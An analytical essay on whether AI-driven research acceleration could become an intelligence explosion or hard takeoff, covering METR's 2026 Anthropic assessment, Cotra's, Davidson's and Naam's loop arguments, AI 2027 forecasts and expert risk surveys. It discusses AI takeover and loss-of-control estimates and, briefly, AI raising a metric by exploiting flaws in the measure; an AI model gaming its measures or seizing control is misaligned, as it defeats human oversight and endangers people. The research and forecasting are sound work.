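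One trip can bring several doublings, so a minimum time for each trip doesn't always set a minimum time for each doubling. Suppose each trip takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year, and passes three million after one more trip. The level stays finite, but the last trip multiplies it by about 1,800. Ord's theorem makes a literal singularity much less likely, but it reduces the chance of a hard takeoff only if the gain from each trip is also modest.

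### Where the acceleration would stop

Ord thinks some minimum generation time is very likely. Some loops are short, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around a fixed model, which might take seconds. He expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model underneath stays the same. Designing better training takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. If the generation time approaches a minimum while each trip brings the same percentage gain, he expects an explosion to go through these phases:

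1. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The loop can't get any shorter, and AI improves exponentially at machine speed.
4. Improvements run out, and progress levels off.

The growth rate keeps rising only in the second phase. Whether that phase leads to a hard takeoff depends on how fast machine speed is and how much room for improvement is left when AI reaches that speed. In Solomonoff's example with the three-month minimum, the third phase is only eight times as fast as the first.

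Several limits could end runaway progress. Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn some facts and can't predict every chaotic system. Silicon chips may have a lower limit than other hardware, and neural networks may be worse than some undiscovered design. Training data may lack what an AI needs to learn certain skills. A weakness in the AI that began the process could also stop it much earlier, so an intelligence explosion needn't produce a machine close to the limits of intelligence.

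None of this makes the acceleration safe. Ord notes that running at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. It would also be hard to tell in advance how far an acceleration will go. A growth rate that rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% never leads to a singularity if it keeps rising by the same amount each month, even though it looks explosive. Measurements from a limited period can't rule a singularity in or out, because returns may change later. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two longest kinds of training.

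## What measurements inside AI companies show

Growth models depend on quantities that only AI companies can measure, such as how much of their research AI does and how long each new model takes to build. In 2026 a few companies began to share some of this information. The most detailed study so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work and by how much.

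### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026; Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, but they learned when most of the staff got access to each internal model, which matters because a model can help build its successor before the public has heard of either.

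Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the old trend was about 15 points a year. Other ways of analysing the data give quite different answers:

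| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A speed-up of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from none. METR suggested that the figure is lower with all developers included either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR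 said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

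Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined the doubling with AI's 80% share to get a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. If the total speed-up was actually 1.4 times, the same share gives only about 1.3. In both cases, the speed-up came mostly from people using AI to do research faster. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

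Readers outside Anthropic can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said this information could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but regrets that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration over the next year rests on that analysis.

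METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment, and it kept control of its conclusions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The assessment is much better evidence than a company's claims about itself, but for outsiders it is closer to expert testimony than to a published experiment.

### Anthropic's threshold

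Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

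In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were reaching their ceiling. Brinsa adds that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

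Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement that confirms METR's.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

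According to an October 2026 Decrypt article, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

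A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. The two statements could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need increasing help from AI just to maintain its pace. AI would then account for much of the progress even though the pace had not increased.

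The difference between the two companies may also be real. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier set of estimates, includes a guess that Google DeepMind was getting a much smaller speed-up than its rivals because its models were worse at coding and AI research. If AI has to reach a certain level before it speeds up research noticeably, one company will reach that level first. But Google's result shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without its models improving any faster.

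### What a doubling implies, and Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling what researchers can do.

The first is that models improve through both better software and more computing power for training. If each supplies half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If software supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

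Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up, so making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks that after several months researchers need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. She compares this to a bubble in which they experience ten days for each day outside. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly converts working four times as fast into 1.75 times the progress.

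The agreement with the polls is weaker support than it seems, because employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an early 2025 study, developers overestimated their speed-up by about 40 percentage points, according to METR's later survey of AI use (2026).

Cotra then considers how the acceleration could compound. Better models make researchers more productive, so the next models arrive sooner and raise productivity further. She calculates that what she calls a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. The mechanism is plausible. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), cites Anthropic's estimate that its AI "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from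 under 1% six months earlier. If this share keeps growing at a similar rate, AI could soon be doing most of the research.

Even so, her arithmetic shows how far a doubling is from a hard takeoff. The same model, with software supplying between half and two-thirds of progress, gives these requirements:

| Overall pace of progress | Increase in research labour needed |
|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 6 to 9 times |
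| 10 times (an intelligence explosion) | 210 to 360 times |
| 130 times (a hard takeoff) | 38,000 to 67,000 times |

These figures would be higher if they included the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and lower if they included any growth in computing power beyond the old trend. A company that can run millions of AI researchers might still reach a 130-fold pace, but only if those researchers became enormously more useful than they are now. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore much stronger evidence for an intelligence explosion than for a takeoff within weeks.

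### Nearer automation or a stronger loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings strongly support the conclusion that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately support the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating once it does. People tend to draw these two conclusions together.

He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models add research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better models. The first link now looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores brought a large rise in useful labour.

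The second link depends on whether labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Computing power at Anthropic didn't start growing faster, yet the pace of progress roughly doubled. This counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. A shortage of chips could still start to limit progress at three or five times the old pace, which Davidson always considered more plausible than the strictest theories.

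The third link is only a little stronger than he had believed. Some recent progress came from research becoming temporarily easier, for instance through gains from reinforcement learning. He concludes that continued acceleration "could go either way". He also expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway, and he doesn't think people could handle that.

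### Time horizons

METR also tracks the time horizons of publicly available models, mostly on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they complete tasks of that length about half the time. The first three rows below come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

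| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10 times |

The latest pace is nearly double the long-run average, but only about 1.7 times the pace in 2024 and 1.2 times the pace in 2025. METR's baseline for Anthropic covers most of those two years, so the fairest ratio is between 1.2 and 1.7, close to the 1.4 that METR found for all developers together. The match is only approximate because METR changed its tasks over time.

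The trend also seems to have steadied. After an earlier update, Time Horizon 1.1, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Growth hadn't slowed by November, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year. On this measure, public models have been improving at a faster exponential rate, with no clear sign that the rate is still increasing.

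Time horizons are based mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and AI is weaker on other tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction may be more like these tasks than like fixing a program, because nobody finds out for months whether the choice was good. If so, a horizon of several days on coding tasks is weak evidence of how soon AI could run a research department.

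### Better models without larger training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Developers used about 10^26 operations for the largest models in early 2025. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

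Anthropic seems to have kept improving its models without exceeding the training scale of early 2025, which strengthens the case for a software intelligence explosion. Earlier research that Tadepalli cites had found that most past efficiency gains depended on ever larger training runs, which would make progress harder on a fixed stock of chips.

But the evidence has gaps. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the claim covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have exceeded the limit. Anthropic's own training runs may also have grown a lot while staying under it. And a company can hold the size of each run steady while spending much more on experiments, the resource that could run short according to growth models. Kaplan's account shows that software matters a great deal, but software could drive most progress for years while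 the rate of progress stays constant.

### Where is the explosion?

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects it to progress much faster than almost any other technology. But he thinks each step takes exponentially more resources, and that much of AI's help goes into keeping up the existing pace. He says he could be wrong and that better data might change his conclusion.

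Naam published this in September, almost six weeks before METR's assessment, and METR's findings weaken his claim that there were no signs of acceleration. His argument about the strength of the loop holds up better. In the chain-reaction picture, if the loop is five to ten times too weak, each improvement leads to between 0.1 and 0.2 further ones. Every improvement that people make would then result in a total of 1.1 to 1.25 improvements, including the original.

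A speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI would need a stronger loop, in which each improvement leads to about 0.4 more. The lower estimate of 1.3 times needs only 0.23, which is close to Naam's range. Both are well below the threshold of 1. This rough conversion assumes that the acceleration has settled. If the loop is still gaining strength, it could be stronger than the past year's average suggests. METR's result therefore makes Naam's figure look too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

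The amount of code written is also a doubtful measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa suggested reasons why the gain might be smaller, though some colleagues there disagreed with his modelling. AI might write code that is more than twice as long as necessary. It might also make people more than 20 times as fast at producing code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as the rest, and some researchers may write code because it is fun. One commenter on the note had seen a product development team that could test many more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

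If half of a researcher's work were not coding, and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of both kinds of work, even instant coding could only double the output of useful code. The eightfold rise in code output means researchers are using code in place of other work, producing a lot of code that isn't useful, or both.

Company incentives make all these figures harder to interpret. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's results came out, and investors like to hear that progress is speeding up. But a company that admits to crossing a safety threshold invites regulation, and Anthropic's public statement in August was on the cautious side. Some popular figures also measure spending instead of results. Patel reports that the OpenAI researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. That increase shows that they want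 more AI, but not how much they get out of it.

### Patel's replies

In his essay, Patel predicts superintelligence by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at. Solving problems gives mathematicians only part of what they want, because they also want to understand their subject. AI companies mainly want a method that makes models better, whether or not anyone understands why, so AI's persistence and wide reading may be enough to find one.

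He answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One, who used AI every day at work, said he saw nothing like this. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he argued that if AI becomes very good at the narrow job of AI research, the resulting methods will improve models at everything else. He expects this to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so progress would be roughly six times as fast as before, which is less than a tenfold acceleration and far short of a hard takeoff.

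Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. Once researchers turn a vague goal into a number, AI can raise the number, but may do so by exploiting flaws in the measure. Patel replied that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and others could be how fast it masters a new video game or whether it could work out general relativity after reading only texts written before 1700. He also described a study in which better data explained more of the progress in initial training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering and from synthetic text, which AI researchers can handle without being experts in other fields.

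His reply is convincing for the first stage of training, where predicting text is the goal itself, but less convincing for later stages. METR asked models to devise new tests of AI, which is close to the job Wu had in mind, and they produced nothing its staff could use. Patel may be right that AI can make a lot of progress with the measures people have already invented. Whether that is enough for a runaway depends on how soon those measures stop being useful, and several of Anthropic's were already close to their ceiling.

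### Three patterns that start the same way

Suppose a company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. This could be a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace, a shift to a faster steady pace, or the start of a runaway. The table assumes that the pace in a runaway rises by a constant percentage each month.

| | Progress after 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months | Pace at 24 months |
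|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 2 years | 2.5 years | 3 years | 1 times |
| Faster steady pace | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 2 times |
| Runaway | 2 years | 4.4 years | 9 years | 12 times |

The three are identical after one year, which is about the period METR's figures cover, and easy to distinguish after two. Even in this runaway, the pace takes almost four years from the start to reach the 130-fold speed of a hard takeoff, though a loop that strengthens over time would get there sooner.

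The existing data count against the simplest jump, a single step with the same trend before and after. Data from public models alone fit such a step when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest model family. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out, since adding the latest ones raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But when dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fit the data well. That would combine the first two patterns, and nothing in the public data shows a third.

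An earlier speedup came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that these models brought a sudden jump in performance and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch couldn't determine the exact rate, and one of its four measures showed no acceleration. People developed the method and put more computing power behind it, so progress can speed up a lot without AI doing the research.

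The most useful new measurement would be of the speed-up itself, repeated every few months. Anthropic's old trend was about 15 points a year. Starting from that trend, the last quarter of the first year would add about 4 points after a single jump, 7.5 at a steady doubled pace and 11 in the runaway. Two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same model differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, so these gaps are large enough to see, but probably only with several models per quarter. Each model should be dated from when staff first used it. Anthropic's new loss curve, which tracks how well its models predict text, includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and the November one is well ahead of anything the public can use.

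Companies could also report their generation times, as Ord suggests. If a company keeps taking three months to produce each successor, and each improves on the last by the same amount, its progress is fast but steady, not runaway.

Neither measurement identifies the cause. A company could find out how much AI contributes by randomly assigning some projects to teams that use only last year's models and comparing the results. This would separate AI's help from the effects of hiring and new methods much better than METR's subjective 80% figure does. The trial would slow the company's progress somewhat, which may be why nobody has published one at this scale.

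In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. That division would help show whether experiments are becoming the bottleneck. But midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and capabilities.

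The loss curves that OpenAI published in November and Anthropic in December can help show whether companies sped up mainly by spending more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan explains that this loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins. If that spending was the main cause, the loss would keep falling at its old rate, and the acceleration should fade once the spending can't grow as quickly. A loss that falls faster and faster without a matching rise in computing power would be harder to explain that way, and would be much better evidence of a runaway than another doubling in the amount of code.

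## What forecasters and experts estimate

Measurements from inside AI companies cover only the last year or two, so estimates of what might happen once AI reaches human level rely mostly on opinion. Almost nobody has asked for the probability of a takeoff within weeks, but some answers to other questions put a limit on it.

### From a sceptical panel to 2,778 researchers

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a panel of experts consider the long-term future of the field. The panel read earlier writing about the intelligence explosion, and its interim report recorded "overall skepticism" about an explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. That phrase doesn't give a probability, and it would be consistent with every panel member putting the chance of an explosion at 5%.

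Hanson cited the panel as an example of rational people who doubted a hard takeoff, and said most economists he had talked to were much more sceptical than he was. Someone replied that a sceptic's opinion should count only if the sceptic had learned the basics of the subject. The same person acknowledged that a strict test of knowledge would leave only enthusiasts and a loose one would include people who insist AI will never do things it already does, a problem every later survey has also had.

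AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. For the question quoted in the survey write-up, respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly right: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. The median answer in 2022 was "about even chance", and in 2023 a small majority again gave the argument at least even odds.

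That is a high rating for an intelligence explosion, but it assumes that AI already does nearly all research. Another version of the question comes closer to describing a hard takeoff. In 2016, the median AI researcher surveyed saw a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 50% chance within thirty years. Someone who sees a 10% chance of this within two years can't consistently see a higher chance of it within two weeks. The median researcher therefore gave a hard takeoff at most a 10% chance, even assuming human-level AI.

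### The 5% chance of extinction

The best-known estimate from these surveys comes from 2023, when AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The median was also 5% when the question covered only the next hundred years, and 10% when it covered extinction or disempowerment because people fail to control AI.

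Naming loss of control as the cause apparently doubled the typical estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction. The estimate should not have been higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers well the common objection that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

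However, if people who can hardly remember thinking about the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts itself says some respondents may write 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. That can't explain all the concern, since between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The survey is strong evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but we can't infer much from it about how large the danger is.

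Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the AI Impacts survey framed the question. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a British survey that avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers "What worries you most about AI?" without mentioning any particular danger. Its results were very different, but according to AI Impacts, only 4% responded, compared with 15% for its own survey. An open question also measures what comes to mind first. Someone whose greatest worry is misinformation might still put the chance of extinction at 5%, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

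Estimates depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same extinction question before the event began. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain part of the difference, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are plainly not a random sample.

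In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone might hold that preference whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

### Estimates from individuals

Individual researchers often give much higher numbers, but usually for different events. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two estimates of the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*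 reports Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

These estimates aren't directly comparable, because Williams's 70% assumes no slowdown. If he thought there was a 50% chance of a slowdown, and that it would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35%.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within the following 300 years, which implies about a 9% chance of extinction by that route. A newspaper could accurately report his estimate of the danger as 35%, meaning takeover, or 9%, meaning extinction. Neither figure depends on how fast the takeoff is.

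### The forecast for 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within three years. The project is a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** An AI company would rather lose all its human researchers and rely on its AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
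- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI does better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and his co-authors all expected it later than he did.

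The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now attribute to AI. They then tried several ways of extending the trend:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
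| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely heavily on recent information from one company, much of it from METR's study. When Lifland and colleagues also required their full model to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May, it predicted a later date.

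The project's dates have moved in both directions. Each forecast in this table is Kokotajlo's.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | the same | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
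| November 2026 | SAR | probably in 2027 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out, but the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it earlier again, mainly because AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than they had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident", but the forecast changed sharply three months later.

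Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence. But if their predicted dates move by years within a single year, all of those dates, including the latest, should carry wide margins of error.

The people best known for predicting an imminent intelligence explosion expect it to last months or longer, so their forecast also doesn't describe a hard takeoff. Suppose one of them gave SAR, AI that could replace the human researchers, a 75% chance of arriving in 2027, and TED-AI, which would outdo top experts at nearly everything, a 50% chance. In two-thirds of the cases where SAR arrived that year, TED-AI would also arrive before the year ended, a process that would take months. Even in *AI 2027*, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes most of a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) slowed the scenario down to match the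 actual pace of 2025, and the rise then took from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people have begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He calls it a realistic possibility, "although unlikely", that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. He also reports that Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a comparatively gradual takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano's change of mind is notable because he wasn't already committed to a sudden takeoff, but it isn't independent of the AI Futures Project's change, since both were responding to much the same news.

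### Panels that expect 2050

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AI reaches that level this century.

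This milestone is in one way easier than TED-AI, which has to beat the best experts and not just most professionals. Yet the typical forecast for it is two decades later. Part of the difference comes from the word "every". AI that could do the work of nearly all office staff would still miss the Institute's milestone if it couldn't do a judge's job, whereas TED-AI only has to manage virtually all tasks. The panel also answered about six months before METR's assessment. The rest of the difference is probably real disagreement about how much further recent trends will go.

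AI Impacts' surveys show even more clearly how much a word can matter. In 2023 it asked some people when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be about the same because an occupation is a collection of tasks. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

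Those dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose a curve to fit each person's answers and a method for combining the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Readers of a February 2026 survey disagreed over the same issue. Its 59 respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who had agreed to make their answers public. They seemed about ten times more certain about dates than AI researchers had been in 2023. One reader thought this was because the newer survey set the threshold at 90% instead of requiring AI to do everything. Another thought it was because the survey had asked a different kind of person. Both effects are probably large, and the only way to separate them is to ask the two groups the same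 question. People who have built careers on AI risk are also very likely to think the risk is large and close, so agreement among the 59 is little more evidence than one respondent's answer.

None of these milestones measures how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study published by METR, is closer to the subject because it is about AI research speeding up so much that many years of progress happen within months. A larger, annual version would be more relevant to an intelligence explosion than another survey about milestone dates.

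The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on how long the first superintelligence will take to arrive after a weak form of general AI. When someone asked Shlegeris for his answer, he declined to work through the definitions because he suspected the result would depend on "finicky details". He was right to be careful, because the gap depends on which AI counts as the starting point. It could be many years from an AI that can pass a few difficult tests, but might be months from one that can run a research department. The same forecaster could give both answers without changing their view of takeoff.

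### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

Surveys can't show whether people disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other in its earlier tournament. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were seriously concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. All the concerned participants were experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and the charity that funded the study.

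The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Both sides learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but they hardly changed their minds:

| | Median estimate at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

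The concerned group's estimate began 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended about 170 times as high. The discussions didn't account for all of even that small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

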